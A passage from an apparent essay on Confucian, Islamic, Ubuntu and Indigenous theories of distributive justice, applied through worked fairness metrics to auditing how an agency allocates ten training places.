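He bases the second principle on gong, or impartiality, which forbids a ruler to care about some subjects and neglect others. He is less sure that the first is a principle of justice, because its basis in the texts could also be benevolence. But a government that had plenty of grain and let some people starve would be favouring the rest, so impartiality may support the first principle too.

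In this account, how much is enough depends on what material goods are for. People need them to develop virtues and care for their families, and past a certain point more wealth neither helps nor hinders these aims. Inequality above that point is not unjust, although Confucians may still worry that extreme gaps will disturb social harmony. Chan (2022), in *Social Justice and Welfare in Early Confucianism*, later set the threshold at what a person generally needs to live decently and feel secure enough to pursue an ethical life.

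The principle of merit concerns people's actual abilities, not how they acquired them. Chan says that Confucian justice does not treat unequal talents or family backgrounds as unjust in themselves, though it requires education for all. Ambedkar would have objected that selecting people this way mostly rewards privilege.

Chinese governments wrote part of this duty into law. Chan draws on a 1911 history by Chen Huan-Chang, which describes a decree of 1386 granting six bushels of rice a year to widowers, widows, orphans and people living alone. Poor people over eighty received monthly rice, wine and meat, though a simple means test denied the rice to those who owned some farmland. Under the Qing dynasty, an official who failed to support the destitute could receive sixty blows. These laws are good evidence that governments recognised the duty, but not that poor people had enough. The old texts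 are also a poor guide to how people share today, since Chinese participants in the 60-country experiment were the most willing to let a lottery winner keep everything.

Other Confucian accounts set the threshold elsewhere or add further grounds for unequal shares. Jin combines Confucius and Mencius with Xunzi, a later Confucian who thought that people would fight over scarce goods unless society assigned them ranks. On Jin's account, each person should receive a reasonable minimum, and shares above it should be proportional to contribution and social status. Jin adds that a poor society can meet its duty to provide the minimum by making serious efforts, even if what it provides does not cover basic needs. This is a sensible standard for assigning blame, but it makes failure hard to detect because any government can claim to have made serious efforts.

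Yao and Qin (2021), in *Yao Yang and Qin Zizhong on Confucianism and Inequality*, set the threshold by distinguishing three kinds of people. Some have excellent endowments, some have average ones and must work harder for the same results, and some have disabilities or family circumstances that prevent them from realising the value of their lives. Yao and Qin would compensate only the third kind. On the training course, this would probably mean helping the nine poor applicants and ignoring differences among the other eleven.

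### Family before strangers

Ruiping Fan's *Reconstructionist Confucianism* gives a very different reading, which defends favouring one's family against Western individualism. Two chapters are subtitled "Why Rawlsian Social Justice is Vicious" and "Treating People as Unequals". In this view, obligations are strongest within the family and weaken as relationships become more distant, so a moral theory is wrong to start from equal citizens.

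Mencius gives this reading some support. A follower of the rival philosopher Mozi told him that people should love everyone equally. In Legge's translation, Mencius asked whether the man really felt the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for his brother's child. In *Love's Extension*, Lambert finds that classical Confucian thought consistently puts family first and appears to lack a developed ideal of impartiality. This is a problem for an account of justice that rests on impartiality.

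The conflict is less severe for a public agency than for a private person. Mencius was discussing affection and the burial of parents, whereas the passages on gong concern rulers. He also told a king to begin with his own elderly relatives and then extend the same treatment to other people's. A Confucian can therefore favour relatives at home and still think it wrong for a clerk to give her own nephew a training place. Graded obligation matters more in deciding when the agency should step in. Chan accepts that family and village provide care and mutual aid, and that the government helps directly when these are not enough.

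Several scholars doubt that the early Confucians had a theory of distributive justice. Wang (2020), in *Individual Rights or Community?*, interprets royal provision as a form of care within a moral community. *The Concept of Yi in the Mencius and Problems of Distributive Justice* (2014) argues against deriving rules for sharing burdens and benefits from the cases where Mencius speaks of what is right. Erin Cline warns against crediting ancient thinkers with a theory that a modern philosopher has built from their remarks. Murphy and Weber (2016), in *Ideas of justice and reconstructions of Confucian justice*, compare three such theories, including Chan's and Fan's, without fully endorsing any of them. They observe that each was meant to be comparable with modern Western theories. If Chan's principles resemble Western ones, this may be partly because he was looking for principles of that kind.

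An auditor can count how many destitute people received help without deciding whether to call that help justice or care. The label matters more to a person who received nothing and wants to know whether she can complain.

### Zakat

Islamic law requires Muslims with enough wealth to make a yearly transfer called zakat, which is one of the five pillars of Islam. After Muhammad's death, the first caliph, Abu Bakr, went to war against tribes that refused to pay it. The Qur'an (70:24–25) praises believers in whose wealth there is a known right for those who ask and those who are deprived. So the poor have a claim to part of what the rich hold, and a rich person who withholds it wrongs them.

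A person owes zakat on savings held for a lunar year if they reach a threshold called the nisab. The traditional threshold is 20 gold dinars or 200 silver dirhams, which modern authorities commonly put at about 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver. The usual rate is 2.5 percent, but crops have different rates. Men and women pay at the same rate, whereas Islamic inheritance law often gives them different shares.

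Suppose gold costs 100 a gram, which makes the threshold 8,500. A woman with savings of 8,000 owes nothing. A woman with 10,000 owes 250, because the rate applies to all her savings, not just the 1,500 above the threshold. If silver costs 2 a gram, the silver threshold is only 1,190, and the first woman owes 200 under it. The two thresholds had roughly the same value in early Islam, but silver has since become much cheaper relative to gold, so many people of modest means now have to pay under the silver threshold but not under the gold one.

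Verse 9:60 of the Qur'an lists eight classes of recipient:

- the poor
- the needy
- the people who collect and administer zakat
- people whose hearts the community hopes to win over
- slaves or captives seeking freedom
- debtors
- those working in the cause of God
- stranded travellers

Some of these people may not be poor. A traveller may have money at home that she cannot reach, and a debtor may have a good salary. An auditor who judged a zakat fund's payments by recipients' income alone would report errors where the fund had followed the verse.

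The schools of Islamic law disagree about who counts as poor. The Hanafi school counts people as poor if their wealth beyond basic needs falls short of the nisab, so the same threshold separates payers from recipients. The other three main Sunni schools ask whether people have enough for their needs, and those who don't may qualify even if they own more than the nisab. The schools also differ over how much to give. Maliki and Hanbali jurists usually aim to cover a year's needs, while many Shafi'i jurists would buy a craftsman the tools of his trade so that he need not ask again, which is closer to what a training place provides.

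Two further rules restrict who can receive zakat. A man cannot give it to his wife, parents or children, because he already owes them maintenance. This resembles the Confucian division of labour between family and state. Most classical jurists also reserved the share of the poor for Muslims. However, the eighth-century jurist Abu Yusuf reports that the caliph Umar cited the same verse when granting support to an old Jewish beggar. If a public agency in a religiously mixed country followed the majority rule, an audit by religion would correctly report a selection rate of zero for non-Muslims, and the agency would need another fund for poor people of other faiths.

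### Al-Sadr's theory of distribution

Zakat concerns only part of a society's wealth. Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr, an Iraqi Shia jurist, proposed a complete theory of distribution in *Iqtisaduna* ("Our Economics", 1961), which he wrote as an alternative to both capitalism and Marxism. He begins with natural resources, and argues that people gain rights to land or minerals through labour, such as by cultivating waste land, and not merely by seizing them. The community also keeps a claim on what nature provides.

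Al-Sadr then bases the distribution of income on work and need. People who can earn a good living receive what they earn. People who cannot work receive support based on need. People who work but earn too little have a claim on both grounds.

Muslims must meet one another's urgent needs as far as they are able. The state must guarantee an adequate standard of living, not only survival. Al-Sadr bases this duty on the community's claim to natural resources, so a disabled person who receives support is drawing on property in which she already has a share.

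Al-Sadr considers a person poor if she falls short of her society's normal standard of living, so his threshold rises as the society grows richer. He allows incomes to differ but holds that living standards should not diverge too far. A country where everyone lived decently and a few people lived in palaces might satisfy Chan's principles but would probably not satisfy al-Sadr's.

Al-Sadr's theory, like the modern Confucian ones, is a reconstruction. He acknowledged that he had selected rulings from different jurists to assemble a coherent doctrine. Calling his theory "the Islamic view" would ignore the jurists whose rulings he left out.

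### Coverage and average shortfall

An auditor can turn the common element in these traditions into two measures. The first is coverage, the share of people below the threshold whom the system serves:

coverage = people below the threshold who are served / all people below the threshold

The second is how far people still are from having enough. If z is the threshold, yᵢ is what person i has after the allocation, and n is the number of people who started below the threshold, then

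average shortfall = (1/n) × Σ max(0, z − yᵢ)

Anyone above the threshold counts as 0, so one person's surplus cannot cancel another's deficit. Economists use closely related versions of both measures to study poverty.

A need-first rule admits poor applicants first and fills any remaining places by rank. The agency that gave priority to the worst off followed this rule when it admitted all nine poor applicants and then applicant 1.

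| | Top-ten rule | Minimum guarantee | Over and above | Need-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 8/12 | 7/12 | 6/12 | 4/12 |
| Selection rate, group B | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 6/8 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.375 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Would complete the course | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Coverage | 2/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 | 9/9 |
| Coverage, group A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Coverage, group B | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 6/6 |

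The over-and-above rule has a perfect selection-rate ratio, but it admits none of the three poor applicants in group A. The need-first rule fails the 0.8 test badly, this time because group A has the lower rate. It also fails the equal opportunity measure, because it selects 2/8 of the qualified applicants in group A and 3/4 of those in group B. By coincidence, it satisfies predictive parity, since half of the people it selects from each group would finish.

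The average shortfall depends on how poor the applicants are and what a place is worth to them. Suppose the poverty line is 100 a week and the course pays trainees 20 a week. Applicants 8 and 9 are 10 below the line, 12 and 13 are 20 below, 14 and 16 are 30 below, 17 is 40 below, 18 is 50 below and 20 is 60 below. The average shortfall for these nine starts at 30. It drops to 27.8 under the top-ten rule, 25.6 under the minimum guarantee, 24.4 under the over-and-above rule and 12.2 under the need-first rule.

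The two reservation rules have the same coverage, but the over-and-above rule reduces the shortfall more because it admits applicant 14 instead of applicant 8, who needs only half of the payment to reach the poverty line. The need-first rule serves all nine poor applicants, but only applicants 8, 9, 12 and 13 reach the line. An agency using this rule could truthfully report coverage of 9/9 even though five of the applicants it helped were still poor.

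The average shortfall drops by the same amount whether the payment goes to applicants 12 and 13, who would then reach the line, or to applicants 18 and 20, who are the poorest but would stay below it. Neither measure shows whether it is better to lift people over the threshold or to help the people furthest from it.

### What the need-first rule costs

The need-first rule gives half of the places to people who would drop out. If a place helps only those who finish, the rule benefits four poor applicants (8, 9, 14 and 16). An agency with perfect foresight could admit the same four along with applicants 1 to 6, and all ten would finish. Coverage would be only 4/9, although the same number of poor people would gain a qualification.

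A place on this course may not be the right help for everyone in need. Chan quotes a passage in which Xunzi wants the government to give disabled people work "commensurate with their abilities" that would feed and clothe them. Applicants 12, 13, 17, 18 and 20 may need money, childcare or a different course. An auditor should therefore measure coverage across all of an agency's programmes, or she will push each programme to admit people whom another could help more. Some of the five might also finish the course if it paid them enough to give up casual work. In that case, the model's prediction partly reflects the poverty that the agency is trying to relieve.

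Confucian principles could also challenge the decision to offer only ten places. Chan argues that the government should provide education for all, and quotes Confucius as saying that in instruction there are no social classes. If the course counts as basic education, all twenty applicants have a claim to a place. If it leads to an office that only a few people can hold, merit should decide who gets in, once everyone has enough by other means.

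### The same formula in Western philosophy

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended the sufficiency principle in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He imagines ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, but only forty units exist. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Having enough therefore matters more in this case than having equal shares.

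His principle supports the same coverage formula as Mencius's advice to kings. An auditor who saw only the result, 2/9, could not tell which of the two the regulator had followed. Calling coverage a non-Western measure would therefore be misleading. The traditions differ in their rules for what goes into the formula.

| | Who must provide | Who qualifies | What sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
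| Frankfurt | Not specified | Anyone without enough | What a person could reasonably be content with |
| Mencius, as Chan reads him | Family and village, then government | Everyone, but first people without family | What people need for a decent and ethical life |
| Zakat | Muslims whose wealth reaches the nisab | Eight classes of people | Jurists' accounts of need, or the nisab |
| Al-Sadr | Other Muslims for urgent needs, the state for an adequate living | People whose work does not support them | The standard of living normal in the society |

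These differences can change a rule's measured coverage. Suppose applicants 8, 9 and 14 have relatives who can support them. If the agency counts only poor people without such relatives, six applicants remain and the top-ten rule admits none of them, so its coverage drops from 2/9 to 0/6.

Counting relatives' support is also risky, because relatives who could help may not. For about two decades, South Korea's basic livelihood programme turned away poor people because officials judged that a parent or child could support them, even if the relative gave nothing. The government largely dropped this test for living-cost benefits in 2021. An auditor who used the official list of eligible people as the denominator would have missed everyone the test wrongly excluded.

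The threshold matters just as much. Kuppler and colleagues cite a modern list of needs that includes protective housing, health care, economic security and safe birth control, while Mencius's list includes silk and meat for the old. Al-Sadr's threshold is relative, so growing prosperity might put applicants 10 and 11 below it as well. The top-ten rule would then cover 3 of the 11 applicants in need. The need-first rule could serve only 10, and the agency would have to decide whom to leave out. Mencius would give priority to people without family, whereas an economist might favor those with the lowest incomes.

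Zakat also makes it possible to audit the people who pay. Closing the nine applicants' original gaps would cost 270 a week, or 14,040 a year, which is slightly less than the zakat due from 57 people with savings of 10,000 each. If those people paid only half of what they owed, even a perfectly run fund would leave some applicants poor. Dividing the amount paid by the amount due would show the underpayment, which no measure based only on the fund's decisions could do.

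Finally, the theories disagree about inequality above the threshold. The philosopher Paula Casal separates two claims that defenders of sufficiency often make together: that it is important for everyone to have enough, and that inequality among people who have enough does not matter. Frankfurt accepts both claims, and so does Chan as far as justice is concerned, but al-Sadr accepts only the first. A regulator who agrees with al-Sadr could therefore require full coverage and also compare the living standards of people above the threshold.

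### Confucian and Islamic ethics in research on AI

Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, applies both traditions to AI systems that would estimate what an unconscious patient would have wanted, such as whether to attempt resuscitation. Hospitals have not yet deployed such systems. Ahmad describes Confucian fairness as "relational harmony rather than impartial equality", and suggests that a system might help relatives negotiate instead of predicting a single preference for the patient. Ahmad also wants the system to respect hierarchy within the family, but does not explain what it should do if the relatives agree on something the patient would have refused.

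The treatment of Islam is vague. Ahmad names divine justice, mercy and consultation, says that decisions must balance care for life with acceptance of God's decree, and concludes that AI systems in Muslim settings should "encode such values". Two developers could follow this advice and build opposite systems, one that continues treatment because life is a trust from God and one that stops because death is God's decree. The paper's most precise proposal is to penalise a wrong recommendation against resuscitation more heavily than a wrong recommendation for it. Ahmad derives this from the medical principle of avoiding harm, which is just as familiar in Western medicine.

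Ahmad argues that measures designed for distributing goods do not suit decisions about dying, so the lack of a distribution rule is deliberate. The paper would be used as a slogan only if a developer cited it to call a loan or welfare system "Confucian" because it promotes harmony, or "Islamic" because it promotes justice, since almost any system could claim as much. A developer's claim to follow the rules of zakat would be easier to disprove, because an auditor could check whether the money had gone to the eight classes of recipients, whether anyone had paid it to his own children, and which definition of poverty the system had used.

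## Ubuntu and justice as a matter of relationships

In Ubuntu, an ethical outlook from southern Africa, isolation from other people is a harm in itself. A poor applicant could suffer this harm even if she received all the support that Mencius or al-Sadr would give her. The Nguni saying associated with the word, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, means that a person is a person through other persons. Other languages of the region have equivalent words, such as *botho* and *hunhu*. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* describes Ubuntu as closely associated with African communalism in general, but not identical to it.

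Philosophers who develop these ideas agree that relationships have moral weight, but they disagree about whether someone can fail to be a person and how far a community may override its members. Both disputes affect who should get what.

### Personhood as an achievement

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the best-known account of personhood in a 1984 essay. He started from the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti's formula, "I am, because we are", and argued that in traditional African thought the community makes someone a person. Beck and Oyowe (2018), in *Who gets a place in Person-Space?*, find three conditions in his account. A person must be a human being with ties to others in a community, must be mature enough to reason about right and wrong, and must use that maturity to carry out the duties of her position and be recognised by others as doing so. On this account, a baby is still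 becoming a person, and an adult who neglects everyone around him may never become one.

This makes "person" a term of praise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, the former Zambian president Kenneth Kaunda called Margaret Thatcher "truly a person" and explained that people achieve personhood to different degrees.

Menkiti described personhood in this sense as a moral status and did not propose it as a rule for allocating goods. An agency that used it as one would have to score applicants on how well they had served their neighbours. A developer could still cite him to justify using "community standing" as a model input, and the model would then penalise anyone whose neighbours happened to dislike her.

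Some people can never meet Menkiti's conditions for being a person. Beck and Oyowe discuss Carla, a girl with severe brain damage whose family played with her, sang to her and cared for her at home. The American philosopher Marya Schechtman counts Carla as a person because others treat her as one. Menkiti's account excludes her, and Beck and Oyowe think his account is the better of the two. Even if they are right about how to use the word "person", it would be hard to defend a health service that gave Carla less care because she could not carry out duties.

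### Gyekye's moderate reply

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, thinks Menkiti overstates the community's role. Menkiti had pointed out that English speakers call a baby "it". Gyekye finds English usage strange evidence about Africa, and adds that Akan, a Ghanaian language, uses the same pronoun for a dog, a child and the oldest man in the village. Menkiti had also observed that African communities mourn children with less ceremony than elders. Gyekye attributes this to other beliefs, such as the Akan fear that too much grief will make the mother infertile.

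Akan speakers say of a cruel or selfish man that he "is not a person". Gyekye takes this as a judgement of the man's conduct, which makes sense only because the speakers think he is capable of behaving better. He argues that people can fail to achieve social status, but not personhood, which depends on capacities such as moral judgement that a community nurtures but does not create. Children have the potential for these capacities, so they are persons too.

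The community therefore only partly makes a person who she is, and she can step back from its values and amend or reject them. Gyekye calls his position moderate communitarianism. He recognises individual rights to equal treatment, property, free speech and association, but holds that a community may occasionally override them to protect its own good. *Radicals versus Moderates* disputes both his criticism of Menkiti and his claim to take rights more seriously. The two men's positions are closer than the labels "radical" and "moderate" suggest, since Gyekye gives no test for when the community's good is important enough to override a right.

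Gyekye puts duties before rights in the distribution of goods. Someone who insists on her right to everything her talents have earned may stop noticing what others need. He would also drop the usual distinction between duty and charity. A person who helps a neighbour in distress does so because the neighbour's situation calls for it, not because the neighbour has a right to it.

The poor have a claim to zakat. On Gyekye's account, by contrast, neighbours who leave a woman in need fail in their duty, but she may have no right to their help. He does accept that a right to education creates a matching duty for a parent, a local authority or the state, so an applicant whom a public agency turned away might still have grounds to complain.

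Gyekye also wants communities to treat what people produce with their talents as a common asset. He quotes Rawls, who describes the distribution of natural talents in almost the same words, and argues that this idea suits a communal society better than one that puts individual rights first. If he is right, applicant 1's high rank on the training course gives her a weaker claim to a place than someone who believes in rewarding desert would think.

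### Metz's principle

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher based in South Africa, has done the most to turn these ideas into a single principle. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), he listed moral judgements that he thought were more common in sub-Saharan Africa than in the West. Several concern distribution, including the judgements that it is wrong to distribute wealth largely according to individual rights instead of need, and wrong to create it mainly through competition instead of cooperation.

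Metz explains these judgements by the value of communal relationship, which has two parts. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as "we" and cooperate on shared ends. They show solidarity when they help one another out of sympathy and for the other person's sake. In his later work, Metz holds that an act is right if it honours people's capacity for such relationships. In *A relational theory of dignity and human rights*, he argues that violating someone's human rights degrades this capacity, whereas the dominant theories treat the violation as an attack on that person's rational nature.

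Honouring people's capacity for communal relationship is different from producing as much harmony as possible. Suppose a village would be more peaceful if the training agency always rejected one unpopular family. An agency that maximised harmony would have a reason to reject them. Metz's principle counts against rejecting them, because members of that family have this capacity as much as anybody else.

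Metz argues that the principle supports individual rights to economic resources, as well as to civil liberties and political power. The most direct reason is solidarity, because people who care about one another do not leave each other in need. Identification is another reason, because someone who lacks food or training may be unable to join in shared projects. Metz's *Relational normative economics* counts mutual aid and creating something new together as relational values, and finds such values in East Asia and Latin America as well as Africa.

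These reasons support meeting needs but don't determine how much each person should get. For example, an agency could honour its applicants' capacity for relationship by helping the poorest, or by training the people most likely to teach their neighbours.

Oyowe (2013) doubts that Ubuntu can support individual freedom and human rights, because African thought usually puts duties first. Metz replies that individual rights follow from relationships. Gyekye takes a middle position, in which people have rights because of their dignity but should not insist on them too often. The three would therefore give different answers to a villager who wants to keep a training place that her neighbours think should go to someone else.

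### Relational ideas in AI ethics

Sabelo Mhlambi brought Ubuntu into the debate about AI with his 2020 paper *From Rationality to Relationality*. According to its abstract in The Living Library, the development of AI has depended on a traditional Western view that rationality makes someone a person. The Berkman Klein Center's summary (2020) gives his main claim, that the harms of automated decisions are in essence violations of relational personhood. So an agency that wrongly rejects an applicant also affects the people who depend on her. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi accepts that seeking fairness and consensus is "always going to be slow". His argument gives reasons to consult people, but it does not provide a way to measure fairness.

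In *Algorithmic Injustices*, Birhane and Cummins (2019) argue that any solution should start from the people a system affects most. They also put understanding before prediction and treat definitions of fairness as open to revision. They too propose no measure of fairness, but an auditor of the training course who followed their approach would talk to rejected applicants before calculating anything, and would ask why group B ranks so low instead of looking for a more accurate ranking.

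*Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) draws on Black feminist thought and on cognitive science research that rejects Descartes's philosophy, so calling this work simply African would be misleading. The thesis also audits two large image datasets used to train AI systems, one of which, Tiny Images, was withdrawn as a result. These audits measure the content of the datasets, such as offensive labels, and not relationships between people.

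Metz's *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021) bears more directly on allocation. Metz gives four reasons against building a machine that does whatever produces the greatest balance of good over bad for human beings: human dignity, group rights, family first and self-sacrifice. Group rights matter most for a public agency, because a sum of individual benefits does not show whether an entire community went without. "Family first" is harder to apply, since few people would want an agency's software to favour the relatives of its staff. Metz's reasons limit what a system may do, but he does not express them as formulas.

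Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, offer the most practical proposal. They object to treating trust as a property that engineers can build into a system and certify. A patient who relies on an AI system is in a relationship with its developers and her hospital, who owe her honesty and respect. Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, similarly assigns responsibility to people and organisations, not to the software.

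Amugongo and colleagues set out four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means explaining openly why developers built a system as they did. One of their examples is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics. Clinicians, pharmacists and patients' representatives would meet in workshops to decide what counts as success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays. They would also watch for unintended effects, such as doctors growing tired of alerts.

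An auditor can measure all of these outcomes, though a hospital in London might well choose the same ones. The relational part is who chooses them. An auditor could check this too, by comparing the people the developers consulted with the people the system affects. The antibiotics case is a scenario, not a trial, so it shows how to apply the principles but is not evidence that they increase trust.

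### A survey on bias in health AI

Philosophers' accounts of African values may differ from what people in African countries think about AI. For *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (2024), Mercy Asiedu and colleagues reviewed earlier research to find characteristics that could lead to unfair treatment by health AI in Africa. They then surveyed 672 members of the public in five African countries and interviewed 28 experts in machine learning, health and policy.

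Participants said that colonial history, country of origin and national income level could make an AI system biased. Auditors in the United States seldom compare groups on any of these. The experts generally thought colonial history was relevant to how companies develop and use AI in Africa, but most members of the public saw no direct link between AI and colonialism.

The disagreement is a reason not to let a few specialists speak for a continent. The specialists may still be right, since people may be unaware of how a system's history affects them. The study was about sources of bias, so it provides little evidence on whether the public would accept Metz's principle or prefer to share medicine differently.

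### Four villages and ten places

None of this work gives a formula that an auditor could apply to the training course, but a simple one is easy to construct. Suppose the twenty applicants come from four villages, each with three applicants from group A and two from group B. The agency is choosing between the over-and-above rule with three reserved places and a wider selection that replaces applicants 7, 12 and 14 with 11, 16 and 18.

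| Village | Applicants | Over-and-above rule admits | Wider selection admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1, 3, 5, 6, 12 | All five | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| East | 2, 4, 7, 9, 14 | All five | 2, 4, 9 |
| South | 8, 11, 15, 18, 19 | Nobody | 11, 18 |
| West | 10, 13, 16, 17, 20 | Nobody | 16 |

The two selections score the same on the common measures. Each admits half of each group (6 of 12 in group A and 4 of 8 in group B) and three quarters of the qualified applicants in each group (6 of 8 and 3 of 4). Each also admits none of the unqualified applicants in group A and one of the four in group B. Nine people finish the course either way, so an agency that only wanted to maximise completions would have no reason to prefer one selection. The selections score the same even on the measures of need, because each admits three of the nine poor applicants and leaves the same average shortfall.

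A measure that does distinguish them is

share of villages left out = villages with applicants but nobody selected / villages with applicants

This is 2/4 under the over-and-above rule and 0/4 under the wider selection. The measure is an illustration, not a published Ubuntu metric. The reason for using it comes from Metz's two kinds of relationship. If the course never admits anyone they know, people in South and West have less reason to think of it as something "we" run, and they have no trained neighbour to learn from.

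An auditor could instead treat the village as the protected attribute and compute the usual selection-rate ratio. Under the over-and-above rule, the rates are 5/5 in two villages and 0/5 in the others, so the ratio is 0. Under the wider selection, they are 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the ratio is 0.25. Both fail the 0.8 test, which requires nearly equal rates, whereas the share left out requires only that every village have someone on the course.

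Including every village means that applicant 7 loses a place to applicant 11, who has a lower rank. This would count as a fault under the test for justified envy. Both applicants would finish, but an agency that relied on the model's ranking would expect fewer completions if it spread the places across villages.

The measure is also crude. If the agency had ten places and applicants from thirty villages, it would have to leave out at least twenty villages. It could then count over several years and check that the same villages did not always miss out. The measure does not capture relationships either. Applicant 16 might finish the course, move to the city and never speak to anyone in West again. To find out, the auditor would have to return later and ask whether graduates had helped their neighbours and whether rejected applicants still regarded the course as theirs.

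### The charge of vagueness

Many writers on AI praise Ubuntu without applying it. Afrika Techno Policy's blog post *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes the usual pattern. An author lists problems such as bias and exclusion, introduces Ubuntu as an alternative to individualism, and then recommends solidarity and care without explaining what anyone should do differently. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, similarly complains that a developer cannot tell from the saying about persons how to design a system.

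Metz answers that his interpretation is precise enough to guide decisions, and applies it to South African disputes over land reform, political power and the use of deadly force. Afrika Techno Policy also gives examples where relational thinking changes the analysis. For instance, if one person's data reveals facts about her relatives and neighbours, her consent alone cannot justify collecting it.

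The village example suggests a fair way to judge the dispute, which is to ask whether a developer who appeals to Ubuntu can name two allocations that the common measures treat alike and explain why one is better. Metz's principle gives a reason to prefer the wider selection, so it is not empty. But it narrows the choice less than a formula would, because someone could also use it to defend the over-and-above rule by arguing that training ten people from two villages would create stronger working ties among them.

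### Pressure on dissenters

An ethic of harmony can disadvantage people who disagree with their neighbours. If a village has to agree on whom to send for training, a young woman who has quarrelled with the elders may have little chance of being chosen. Afrika Techno Policy reports that Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) raise this problem from an African feminist perspective, arguing that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can keep women marginalised. They point to women farmers and carers near mines and electronic-waste sites, who bear much of the harm from producing and discarding AI hardware.

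Gyekye replies that communities change because individuals question them, so a community that silences its critics damages itself. Metz can add that a village that ignores a woman's objections fails to honour her capacity to take part in its common life. Both are good replies to the claim that Ubuntu requires conformity, but they are less reassuring in practice, because Gyekye lets the community override rights, and the people who decide when to do so may be the ones the woman is criticising.

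The measure of villages left out would not detect the problem, because it would still be 0/4 if every village sent only men, or only the elders' sons. An auditor would have to compare men and women within each village and ask people in private whether they felt free to object. The same applies to the workshops that Amugongo and colleagues recommend, where a patient may not want to contradict her own doctor.

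### One name for many traditions

The term "African ethics" covers a wide variety of people. Yilma argues that Ubuntu belongs mainly to southern Africa and may have limited influence even there. South Africa's interim constitution mentioned it, but the final one does not. Metz himself uses "African" mainly for ideas that recur south of the Sahara, which excludes about a dozen northern countries.

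Yilma also examined five national AI strategies, from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's contains anything close to Ubuntu, in a list of concepts that includes peace and solidarity, but it does not use the word. These five were the only African strategies available in English, and some of their drafters relied heavily on foreign models, so the result reflects how officials write policy more than what people in those countries value. The 60-country experiment, in which merit mattered far more to Egyptians than to Tanzanians, is better evidence that values differ between African countries.

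Metz answers that an idea can be more or less African, depending on how prominent it has been in African thought, even if not every African accepts it. This is reasonable, and people use "Western" in the same loose way. But on this view, a regulator in Ghana or Egypt cannot justify adopting an Ubuntu measure simply because the country is in Africa. She would need to show either that people there hold the principle or that it is a good one.

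### Relational equality in Western philosophy

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued since 1999 that justice is primarily about how people relate to one another. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) quotes her view that egalitarian justice should aim "to end oppression", not to remove the effects of bad luck. Its positive aim, in her view, is a community of equals. She also objects to theories that require officials to judge what each person morally deserves.

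Fish and Stark apply her view to algorithmic hiring with a mathematical model of a job market. A firm in the model offers a candidate low wages because it believes other firms will also treat her badly. If every firm reasons this way, each one sees what it expected, and none has a reason to change. The firms need not dislike the candidate, and she may be as skilled as people they pay well. Fish and Stark prove that such an outcome can satisfy equalized odds and demographic parity. It can also satisfy stricter tests, such as the requirement that a person would have received the same treatment had she belonged to another group.

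Measures that compare people cannot detect a wrong if firms treat everyone equally badly. Fish and Stark therefore define "blatant unfairness", a formal condition meant to capture only the most obvious relational wrongs, in games where all players know the rules and the payoffs. So the relational idea that has come closest to a formula in AI research is American.

Anderson and the African philosophers still differ in ways that could affect an audit. Menkiti grades people by how well they carry out their duties, and Anderson wants institutions to avoid that kind of moral judgement. She and Metz would agree much more often, but perhaps not about the villages. Suppose South and West are the richer villages, and most of their young people go to university anyway. Anderson would probably not object to a course that admitted nobody from these two villages, because it would not place their young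 people below anyone. Metz could still see a loss, since the four villages would share one fewer project.

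## Indigenous peoples' collective claims

Metz would have the training agency take the four villages into account, but the agency would still make the decision. In Indigenous writing on data and AI, the main question is who has the authority to decide. Fairness measures sort individuals into statistical groups, but here the claimant is an Indigenous people. It has its own institutions and law, and sometimes a treaty, so unlike a statistical group it can sign an agreement or turn one down. It can therefore have a claim of its own even if a system treats none of its members worse than anybody else.

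Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, applies this idea to data. Governments usually apply the law of the country where data is stored, whereas on the Indigenous view the law of the nation it came from applies. If a company kept a Māori tribe's health records on a server in Sydney, governments would usually treat them as subject to Australian law, but on the Indigenous view they would be under Māori authority. *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision Making* (2020) explains that "nation" here includes tribes and other kinship groups.

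### The CARE principles and the 2020 position paper

The best-known statement of these claims is the CARE principles, which participants in a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted in November 2018, according to ELOKA, an Arctic data service. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* sets them out:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the systems that collect and use their data.
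- Authority to control: others must recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in this data and respect their authority over it.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data must share how its use supports Indigenous self-determination and collective benefit.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage, from collection to reuse.

CARE complements an earlier set of principles called FAIR, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) describes FAIR as covering the technical side of reuse and CARE as covering its ethics. A university could make a dataset about an Indigenous community findable and reusable without giving the community any say in who reuses it.

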